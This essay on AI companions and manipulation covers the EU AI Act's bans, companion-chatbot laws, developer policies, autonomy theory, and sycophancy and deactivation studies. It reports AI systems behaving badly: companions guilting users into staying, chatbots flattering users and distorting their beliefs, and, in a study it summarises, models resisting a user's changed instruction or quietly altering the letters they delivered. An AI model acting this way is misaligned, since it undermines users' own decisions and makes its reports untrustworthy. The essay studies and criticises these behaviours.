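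Fixed limits will still deny some clear-headed adults something they have good reason to want. That is a reason to keep the limits few and to aim them at severe harm and particular methods, rather than at chatbots that people like too much.

### The EU's ban, element by element

The European Union has put limits of this kind into law. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act has banned a short list of practices since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued that month, explain that a company breaks it only if all its conditions are met and a plausible causal link connects them. Carla's companion, which tries to keep her talking by saying it will be lonely, is a useful test case.

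The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive *technique*. A subliminal technique works outside awareness, like an image that flashes by too fast to notice. A purposefully manipulative technique, on the Commission's reading, aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. A system that learned to manipulate from its training data, or by gaming people's ratings, can break the ban even if nobody at the company intended it. However, the Commission excuses incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, also includes techniques that people notice but can't resist. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. Carla's companion claims a feeling it doesn't have, so it very probably meets this condition.

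The technique must materially *distort behaviour* or be intended to do so. The European Commission interprets this as a substantial influence and, following consumer law, treats a likely effect as enough. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but if a system tailors its messages to one person, they can ask how that person would respond. This helps Carla, because her companion may have learned which appeals work on her.

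The distortion has to involve *impaired choice*, meaning that the person becomes appreciably less able to make an informed decision and makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission says an informed decision includes understanding how the system may affect one's own behaviour, and few users of any AI companion understand that. Carla meant to go to bed and stayed up, so a lawyer could make a fair case here too.

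Her complaint probably fails the *significant harm* requirement. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can happen to someone else. The Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. An hour's lost sleep is slight and reversible. But the Commission accepts that short-term effects may count if they happen often, so three hundred late nights would make a stronger case.

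Two of the European Commission's examples concern companion apps. The first uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with possible consequences as serious as suicide. The Commission gives this as an example of psychological harm relevant to the ban. The second has a human-like manner and responds to emotion, which keeps people more engaged, but it is outside the ban because it doesn't otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Many commercial companions presumably fall between these two.

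A running coach can also break the ban. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and leads them to exercise without rest or water, so that some may have heart attacks. The ban would apply even though the provider wanted to make people healthier. If Dana's coach did this, the developer would still be breaking the ban despite her "whatever it takes", because the article contains no exception for users who agreed.

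Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require proof of impaired choice, because people with these vulnerabilities are already less able to protect themselves. The Commission's examples include a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, which is close to what the father who dislikes video games fears. Loneliness alone doesn't count as such a vulnerability because anyone can be lonely, so Carla would have to rely on the first ban.

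### Consent and medical treatment

Consent can affect whether an influence counts as manipulation. The European Commission describes a program that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language, and doesn't regard it as manipulative if it operates openly and users freely choose it. On this reading, though, consent doesn't excuse manipulation that causes significant harm.

The Act's explanatory text also allows lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy or physical rehabilitation, if it follows medical standards, including explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. A therapist could therefore use subliminal cues with a patient who has agreed to them.

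The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 had put an exemption in the article itself for subliminal techniques used for approved therapeutic purposes with specific informed consent. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) feared that companies could escape the ban by writing a therapeutic purpose into their terms of service. They wanted a licensing scheme, and noted that only Belgium and Germany had national frameworks for assessing digital therapies. The final wording is somewhat safer because it also requires compliance with medical standards.

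In a stranger example from the Commission, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. The example doesn't mention whether the smokers agreed to subliminal influence. The Commission's reasoning would be incomplete as a moral judgement, since an honest method might have worked as well. But Article 5 sets the threshold for a very large fine, and a company can stay below it and still wrong its users.

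### Behaviour without preferences

The Act may not cover cases like Omar's app, which turned a novel reader into someone who watches clips. Franklin and colleagues object that the Act protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system could distort what someone wants now and cause harmful behaviour only much later, after regulators had stopped looking. Franklin and colleagues propose that the Act should also prohibit systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. They were criticising the 2023 draft, but the final article still refers only to behaviour.

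In its guidelines on the EU's ban on manipulative AI, the European Commission counts effects on how people form values, opinions and beliefs when it explains subliminal techniques and impaired choice. It also accepts that the harm may come later if it is reasonably likely. So a system that slowly taught people to want something dangerous could break the ban. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could read the term "behaviour" in the ban more narrowly.

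If a system changes only what people enjoy, as Omar's did, it may cause no significant harm for the ban to address. That is probably the right result for a penalty of this size. To punish a change of taste, an authority would first have to settle the disputed question of the baseline. A narrower, more workable rule could cover lasting changes in preference only when a system produces them by a technique the Act already names.

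### The 2026 amendment and enforcement

The EU amended Article 5 this year without filling that gap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, which compares all ten bans now in the article, lists significant harm as a condition for the ban on manipulation but not for the one on intimate imagery. The imagery ban applies when the person shown has not explicitly consented. The user's agreement is irrelevant, as it should be when someone else suffers the harm.

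In May, the European Commission had found in its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that the manipulation ban didn't cover these image generators, because they don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. It also concluded that existing bans may already cover the most harmful companions and addictive designs, and decided to keep monitoring both. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list.

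Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the first bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. The Forum says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, but the Commission says the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how companies behave. Regulators have already acted under privacy law. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of the AI companion Replika €5 million, partly for inadequate age checks.

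Consumer law may eventually cover milder cases. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling and would ban the sale of loot boxes (virtual purchases with unknown contents) to minors (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). The loot-box ban would apply even if a child wanted to buy one, but users would decide for themselves whether to switch off addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal leaves users with too much responsibility. Ana's experience supports this criticism, since she could always stop the countdown but seldom did. As of 12 November, the European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on the proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog,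 *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

### Companion rules in California, New York and China

Laws written for companion chatbots deal mostly with disclosure and crises. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to make clear that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Operators also need a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and for referring people at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from these users. People injured by a violation can sue.

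New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires more frequent reminders for adults. Operators must tell every user that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

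Neither statute bars emotional pressure on users who try to leave. In New York, Carla's companion could remind her that it isn't human, then say it will be lonely without her, and still meet the disclosure rule.

Draft measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 go further. Providers would have to offer an easy way to exit and stop when the user asks to leave. They would also have to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. The draft also forbids providers from making psychological control or dependence a design goal, which matters because an easy exit does little to protect users who no longer want to leave.

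### What the developers promise

In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic directs its Claude models to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses, and businesses that build on it can't instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but if someone depends on it for emotional support, it should also help them find support elsewhere. Users can ask for harsh, undiplomatic feedback.

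OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, directs a model not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. A section added in October 2025, on respecting people's ties to the real world, discourages replies that foster isolation or emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI ranks its rules by who may override them, and users can change defaults such as tone.

Dana could probably get blunt criticism under either document. It is less certain that her distance trick would be allowed, because the coach would be telling her something false, though in a game she had set up.

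These rules are evidence of what the companies want, but they don't prove how a model behaves, because training can fail to produce the behavior a company intended. Standard tests can miss the failure, as they did with the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained. A company can also rewrite its rules, and they don't bind the makers of other companions. The rules do give Carla a published standard she can cite in a complaint.

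### Sunstein's right against manipulation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation. As a moral right, it would hold against governments as well as companies. He is more cautious about making it law, because manipulation is hard to define and a general ban could be vague and too broad. He would begin with particular practices, especially those that resemble theft because they take people's money or time without their consent. A likely candidate is a free trial that quietly becomes a paid subscription.

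Taking something isn't theft if the owner freely gives it away, so Dana could presumably waive a right based on the comparison with theft. Such a right would protect Ben from a coach he never authorised to shame him, but Dana would need a limit she can't waive to protect her from a dangerous coach she had authorised.

### The rules side by side

| Source | Forbids | Permits with consent | Leaves open |
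|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort choices and cause significant harm | Open techniques that users freely choose; lawful medical treatment | Lesser harms, and changes in taste alone |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Significantly harmful exploitation of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Lawful medical treatment | Loneliness by itself |
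| EU bans added in 2026 | AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material | Intimate imagery, if the adult it shows explicitly agrees | Influence on the user |
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Running a companion without a suicide and self-harm protocol; omitting break reminders for known minors | No specific rule | Emotional pressure to stay |
| New York's companion law | Running a companion without crisis referral or regular disclosure | No specific rule | Emotional pressure to stay |
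| China's draft of December 2025 | Obstructing exit; making dependence a design goal | Emotional companionship for minors, if a guardian agrees | How to distinguish attachment from dependence |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Exploiting psychological weaknesses | Harsh feedback | Tricks the user has requested |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2025 | Steering users towards the model's own agenda | Changes to defaults such as tone | Tricks the user has requested |
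| Sunstein's proposed right | Manipulation that takes money or time without consent | Presumably, whatever the person knowingly accepts | Where a general legal ban should begin |

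## Judging the relationship with preferences it has shaped

Carla's companion probably breaks none of these laws. Suppose she has used it for two years and talks to it most evenings. When her sister asks whether it is good for her, she says yes at once, and means it. But those conversations may be part of the reason she says so.

### How approval loses its value

The worry about her answer can be set out as an argument:

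1. Carla's approval is normally good evidence that the relationship is good for her, because she knows her own life better than anyone else does.
2. A manipulative system can produce approval even if the relationship is bad for her.
3. Evidence that would turn up either way can't tell us which is true.
4. So the more easily the system could have produced her approval regardless, the less her approval counts.

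Bayes' rule shows how much less. Let *G* mean that the companion is good for Carla, *B* that it is bad for her, and *A* that she approves of it:

$$\frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(B \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid G)}{P(A \mid B)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose that, before we hear from her, we think the relationship is equally likely to be good or bad. The percentages in the first two columns are invented, and those in the other two columns follow from them.

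| | Approves if it is good | Approves if it is bad | Chance it is good if she approves | Chance it is good if she disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has shaped her judgement | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| The companion is skilled at winning approval | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |

With the skilled companion, Carla's approval raises the chance only from 50% to 53%, but her disapproval would lower it to 25%. Her misgivings therefore deserve more weight than her satisfaction, unless she is only repeating other people's contempt for AI companions. If she says the companion is taking over her life, she says so despite two years of influence in the other direction.

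Even if approval were no evidence that the relationship is good, that wouldn't show that it is bad. We would be back at a 50% chance that it is good, and would need to look for other evidence.

The argument also doesn't make all approval worthless, even though friends and teachers shape us too. The value of her approval as evidence depends on the chance that she would approve of something bad for her, shown in the second column. A good mathematics teacher changes what her pupils enjoy, but pupils seldom learn to enjoy algebra from a teacher who explains badly, so their enjoyment is still a sign of good teaching. Friends get bored, disagree with us and introduce us to people who contradict them, and they can't try out thousands of replies and keep the ones that please us. Some people, such as charming bullies and cult leaders, do win devotion while doing harm, so we discount their followers'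 praise.

Carla can't solve the problem just by thinking harder. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational person becomes too confident if an assistant picks examples to fit what the person already believes. In the paper's experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from a chatbot. Those who used an ordinary GPT model grew 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds, but those who received random examples of the rule discovered it nearly five times as often. Carla's companion could have a similar effect using only accurate reminders, if it often brought up evenings when talking to it had helped and never the dinners she had cancelled to do so.

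### Whether a want is her own

Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a preference a person's own. Some look only at how the person's wants fit together now, while others also look at how the person came to have them.

Harry Frankfurt took the first approach. In his 1971 example, two addicts crave the same drug. One hates the craving and wishes it wouldn't move him to act, and the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought the unwilling addict is driven by a force that isn't his own, whereas the willing addict has made the craving his own by approving of it. He accepted that it makes no difference where these attitudes came from, even if somebody else arranged them.

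This view gives Carla the last word about herself, which is attractive. It also explains what is wrong when someone opens an app while wishing they didn't want to. But a companion that can change what Carla wants may also be able to change how she feels about wanting it.

John Christman therefore added a condition about history. In his account from the early 1990s, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. He also requires that nothing interfered with her ability to reflect. Alfred Mele's best-known case shows why history seems to matter. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she came to value hard work over many years. Her colleague Beth is more easygoing until the dean secretly has her brainwashed overnight into sharing Ann's values. Ann and Beth now want the same things and approve of wanting them.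 Mele holds that only Ann's devotion to work is autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's control over her own mind and left her with values she can't practically get rid of.

Suppose Carla has acquired three wants in her two years with the companion: to talk to it every evening, to write short stories, and to spend Sundays at home instead of at her sister's. She approves of all three, so Frankfurt would count them as hers.

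Her wish to write stories also does well on the historical tests. The companion suggested it, but Carla then joined an evening class, heard what strangers thought of her work and kept writing. She can follow every step that led to the wish and doesn't mind any of them.

The Sundays began with a quarrel, which Carla described to the companion night after night. It agreed with her each time and never asked how things might have looked to her sister. If Carla had seen what was happening, she might well have resisted. But the present Carla has to imagine this, and she already thinks the companion was right. Christman requires that nothing interfere with her reflection, but she is trying to find out whether something has.

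Mele's test doesn't depend on how Carla feels about the way her preferences were shaped. But his case of Beth, who was brainwashed, is little help here, because the companion didn't brainwash Carla. She thought about its replies and could have rung her sister at any time. Like Iago, the companion may have misled her judgement without bypassing it.

The evening talks are even harder to judge, because they give her real relief but guilt has also kept her from leaving. Pettigrew's case of the reluctant parent suggests that the bad origin of a desire needn't count against it forever. But no historical account has a generally accepted answer to how such a desire becomes one's own, or how long that takes.

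Carla can still use both approaches for different purposes. If she disapproves of one of her wants, she has learned something important from Frankfurt's test, because the companion had two years to win her over and failed. If she approves of it, she should then ask about its history. Even a want that is fully her own can be bad for her.

### What people's ratings fail to detect

The table's figure for the chance that Carla would approve of a bad companion was made up. Research can't supply the true figure, but in several studies, people's approval didn't show whether advice was bad or whether they had benefited.

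*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during a week in December 2025. (Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.) A Claude model rated the conversations for their potential to "disempower" users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgements or taking over decisions that ought to express their values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software. Users usually took an active part, asking "am I wrong" or "what should I say" and accepting the answer.

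The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and this held for all three problems. Approval was also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs.

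That last result follows partly from the method, because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". The finding about false beliefs is more worrying, since people can't lower their rating for an error they haven't noticed. But the ratings are limited evidence, because people who rate conversations may be unusual, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better reply. The ratings show that approval is a poor way to detect disempowerment, but not that people would choose to be disempowered.

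Experiments can supply the missing comparison. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the other version, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

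They still liked the agreeable version better. They rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. They described it with words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other group described the critical version that way. The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view, much like the companion's replies about Carla's sister.

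Part of the gap in ratings may reflect annoyance with the critical version rather than a liking for flattery, since most people dislike being told that they behaved badly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to separate the two by including an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions. It compares this with a version of the same model told to put accuracy first and two told to flatter, one mildly and one strongly. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongest flatterer 8.7%.

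Two hundred people then discussed policy questions with one of these versions, and another 198 used one to improve their emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary version was already quite agreeable. On one test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version.

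Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails. So a misleading rating may do little damage in short tasks like these. Carla's case is different because she has used her ratings to decide how to spend two years of evenings.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to her situation. Besides the gap between wanting a chatbot and enjoying it, the trial found that participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. The warm versions made that sense fall faster and sadness at parting rise faster. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Yet the warm versions made no detectable difference to participants' emotional health, loneliness or social ties.

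People assigned to discuss personal matters with the chatbot came to rely on it more than people assigned to discuss politics, but their emotional health was slightly worse at the end of the month (by 0.06 standard deviations). Among people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot, about one extra person in eleven grew sadder to part from it while enjoying it less.

Wanting more of something isn't a bad sign in itself. For 45% of participants in the trial, wanting and liking rose together, as they might in a good friendship. Carla should therefore ask separately whether she wants to keep using the system, whether she still enjoys it and whether her life is going better, because one can be true without the others.

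### When an old pattern overrides a new instruction

Since approval can mislead, Carla might prefer to judge by what she does, though a system that carries out her decisions can also change what she does.

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied what happens when a user changes direction after a long exchange. Six AI models each spent ten rounds advising a simulated executive about a senior employee the executive had removed. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted their shared position, such as an offer to reinstate the employee. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually asked the executive to reconsider first and wrote the message in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models Yang could still test wrote the message in all 130 runs, so the resistance came from the history rather than a general objection to the request.

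Some of the interference was harder to see. Of the 197 messages the models did deliver, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't asked for, such as added apologies.

Yang then tested the effect on 360 people, using assistant replies written in advance. Each participant worked with an assistant on a letter in support of a fictional startup, later decided to withdraw their investment, and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Forty-five sent it, and 11 of those said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. On average, people who received the altered letter felt no more pressure to change their minds than people whose assistant wrote the letter they asked for.

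We can't tell from the experiment how many participants noticed the change. They couldn't edit the letter, though they could ask for revisions. Among participants whose assistant followed instructions, 43% also ended up preferring suspension, so the altered letter doesn't explain every change of mind. Still, the experiment is a warning to anyone whose assistant remembers years of conversation. It is hard to decide how much weight to give an earlier self, but the person should be the one to decide.

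A person can answer this question in advance. In one of the public reports Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The executive had given no such instruction.

Suppose Carla decides to see her sister again and asks the companion to write the message. It writes a warm note suggesting that they meet "when things are calmer". She sends it, but they don't set a date, and a few months later she takes the Sundays without a visit as proof that she never really wanted to go.

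### Five checks and their weaknesses

Carla can't set aside her current preferences, so she needs evidence which the companion has had little chance to influence. She can get some from five checks.

The first is to *write down standards before using the system*. Ideally, Carla would have recorded on the first day what would make her stop, such as sleeping badly or seeing less of her family. Few people do this, but they often leave a similar record. When Carla signed up, she messaged her friend Priya, "If I start cancelling on people for this thing, take my phone away."

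Her old message is an imperfect guide because she knew very little about companions when she wrote it. She may have worried about the wrong things, and some of her priorities may have changed for good reasons. So if she has broken an old standard, she should look for an explanation before concluding that she has gone wrong. Someone with no old message could write the rules they would give a niece who was about to install the same app. Their present self would still be writing the rules, but people are usually less practised at making excuses for a niece than for themselves.

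The second check is to *keep dated records of goals and time use*. Each Sunday, Carla writes down what she hopes to do in the coming week and when she plans to log off each night. She also compares the previous week's plan with her calendar and her phone's usage log.

Records can't show why something changed, and they leave out whatever she didn't think to count. She should keep them on paper or in a plain file, because if the companion summarizes her week, it also chooses what to leave out.

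The third is to *ask an outsider who knew her earlier*. Even strangers who hear only one side of a story can be more critical than a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. Because the posts were chosen for the readers' verdict, the result doesn't show who judges better in general. Someone who knew Carla before she had the companion can also notice what has disappeared from her life.

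But outsiders have their own motives. Carla's sister wants Carla to start visiting on Sundays again, and an old friend may dislike any change. Carla also decides whom to ask, and may avoid the people most likely to object. She will learn more from a narrow question, such as "What did I use to do that I don't do now?", than from asking whether they approve.

The fourth check is to *explain how each new want arose*. Carla notes when each want first appeared, who suggested it, and what she has tested it against since. This is a practical version of the historical approach.

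People are often poor at explaining such things. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved technical problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot, and mostly failed to see how sycophancy had changed the help they got. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic version because their own questions were uninformed. Specific questions may work better. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots on features such as uncritical agreement, and gave highly sycophantic ones much higher scores than less sycophantic ones, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. So Carla could ask when the companion last disagreed with her about her sister, rather than why she prefers to stay at home.

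Correctly explaining why you want something may not make you want it less. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that seemed to be by or about teenagers. Many of the writers knew that the companion was artificial and still felt guilt, obligation or grief. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so we can't infer from them how common this is, but they do show that Carla could trace her guilt to the companion's goodnight messages and feel just as guilty the next evening.

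The last check is for Carla to *question the system only where she can check the answer*. She can ask the companion how many times they talked after midnight last month and compare its answer with her phone. She can ask it to draft the message to her sister, then read the draft for the date and the invitation. She shouldn't ask whether she is happier than she was two years ago, because she can't verify the reply and may give it too much credit. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

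A confession would be no better as evidence. If the companion told her that its developer had trained it to keep her talking, that might be true, but a model can say this without having any information about its training. And if it answers ten small questions correctly, she may be tempted to trust it on a large one.

When the checks disagree, Carla shouldn't simply count how many fall on each side. Her enjoyment, her own account of what she wants and the companion's opinion have all been influenced by the same two years of conversation, so their agreement is little better evidence than any one of them alone. The phone log, the message to Priya and her sister's memory can also be wrong, but for different reasons, so she should take them seriously if they agree.

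Suppose she works through all five. The results are good for her stories, since she planned to write on Tuesdays and mostly did, and the class keeps her in touch with people who criticise her work. The results are less clear for the evening talks. She meant to stop at ten and usually stopped after eleven, but she also rings Priya more often than she used to, and Priya thinks she is calmer. The results are bad for the Sundays. Carla's calendar shows three visits to her sister this year, compared with more than twenty in the year before she signed up. In her diary, she first calls her sister "draining" the morning after a long talk with the companion about the quarrel. She can't remember the companion ever taking her sister's side.

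## Choosing to continue, change the terms or leave

Carla's companion seems to have helped her writing but made her Sundays worse, so she doesn't need to reach a single verdict on it. She can continue as before, change how she uses it, or stop using it.

A user can reasonably continue as before if the evidence from their records and old friends is favorable, any manipulation is slight or permitted, and they could stop without much trouble. Dana's planned week without shaming messages will give her some of this evidence. If she runs less that week but still wants to do her half-marathon, she has a reason to renew her permission for the messages. If she runs just as often, she no longer needs them.

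Changing the terms works best when the user can trace the harm to one part of the system and remove it. Ana can turn off autoplay and keep watching films. Leaving makes more sense when the harm comes from the system's goal. If the developer trained Carla's companion to prolong conversations, the companion may find another way to keep her talking after she forbids it to say it will be lonely. Leaving is also the better choice for someone who has changed the terms twice and slipped back to the old ones both times.

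When the evidence is evenly balanced, the user should prefer the choice that is easier to undo. Carla can usually reinstall an app after a month away, but another year with it may change her enough that she no longer wants to leave. This is a good reason to try a break before deciding.

### What happens when people take a break

Economists tested breaks from social media first. Hunt Allcott and colleagues had American users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and a later experiment included Instagram. These studies found that people who gave up social media could become more sociable offline and feel better. They also showed how to run a randomised trial on people who already use a product by asking a random group of them to stop.

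Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied this method to AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Because the one-day comparison group also gave up AI, any difference between the groups was less likely to come only from one group knowing it was giving something up.

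During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. That is a small effect, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also met people in person more often and felt better supported, but their working hours and emotional state didn't change significantly. Some in the group had started asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. When the researchers asked the group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed experience.

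The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break, at 0.16 standard deviations. By then the fourteen-day group also felt more competent and autonomous than the one-day group, which they hadn't when the break ended. They reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but use did not differ significantly in the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared. Carla should therefore check her phone log before concluding that a break has changed her habits.

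The study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. The fourteen-day group was more likely to finish than the one-day group (86% against 74%), perhaps because its members stood to earn a larger bonus. Among those who finished, 19% of the fourteen-day group and 8% of the one-day group had broken the rules. The participants also used AI very differently from Carla. Of these participants, 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. If asking a chatbot for a recipe can replace a call to a relative, a nightly talk about one's day might replace more contact with people. But a housebound user with nobody to call could easily end a break lonelier.

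Long-term users have the most reason to try one. Loneliness fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the number of minutes they used it each day made no difference.

### What trials of chatbots and companions add

AI companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a companion every day for a week. Their loneliness ratings averaged 36.6 before a conversation and were about 7.6 points lower afterwards, a bigger drop than the participants had predicted. But loneliness also declined over the week in the comparison group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring.

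How good an AI companion looks depends on the alternative. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews studies in which companions relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study it describes, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped. The paper also reports that students who used a wellness companion for six weeks ended up with better emotional and general well-being than students who didn't get the app.

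Longer trials of general chatbots are less encouraging. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Since everyone used a chatbot, the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more talkative, so this result doesn't show that cutting down would help.

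The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's warmth and found no lasting benefit to emotional or social health from the warmer versions. Chen and Hiniker, two researchers at the University of Washington, cite a 2026 randomised trial by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues in which romantic AI companions drew time and energy away from human relationships for some groups of users.

These trials don't settle Carla's case, because they lasted weeks and she has had her companion for two years. But they make it plausible that a companion could comfort her every evening without improving her life, so during a break she should measure more than comfort.

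### What a break is worth

Carla's checks gave unclear results for the evening talks. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the talks are good for her. A month of them is worth +10 if they are good and −15 if they are bad, and leaving is worth 0. All these numbers are invented. If she simply continues, the average value of a month is

$$0.6\times 10 + 0.4\times(-15) = 0$$

so she has no reason to prefer continuing to leaving. Now suppose that she can take a break first, at a cost of 4 in dull evenings and missed comfort. Whether the talks are good or bad, the break gives her the right answer 80% of the time. She will continue for twelve months if the break suggests that the talks are good, and leave otherwise.

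She then continues with good talks in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of cases, and with bad ones in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. A year of good talks is worth 120 and a year of bad ones −180, so the next twelve months are worth

$$0.48\times 120 - 0.08\times 180 = 43.2$$

or 39.2 after the cost of the break. The gain comes from the bad years she avoids, which outweigh the good ones she loses when the break misleads her.

Craving can ruin this. Suppose she misses the companion so much that bad talks look good to her 70% of the time instead of 20%. She will then continue with bad talks in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of cases:

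$$0.48\times 120 - 0.28\times 180 - 4 = 3.2$$

The break is still barely worth taking, but it wouldn't be if bad talks looked good to her more than about 74% of the time. At 80%, good and bad talks would look equally good to her, so she would learn nothing.

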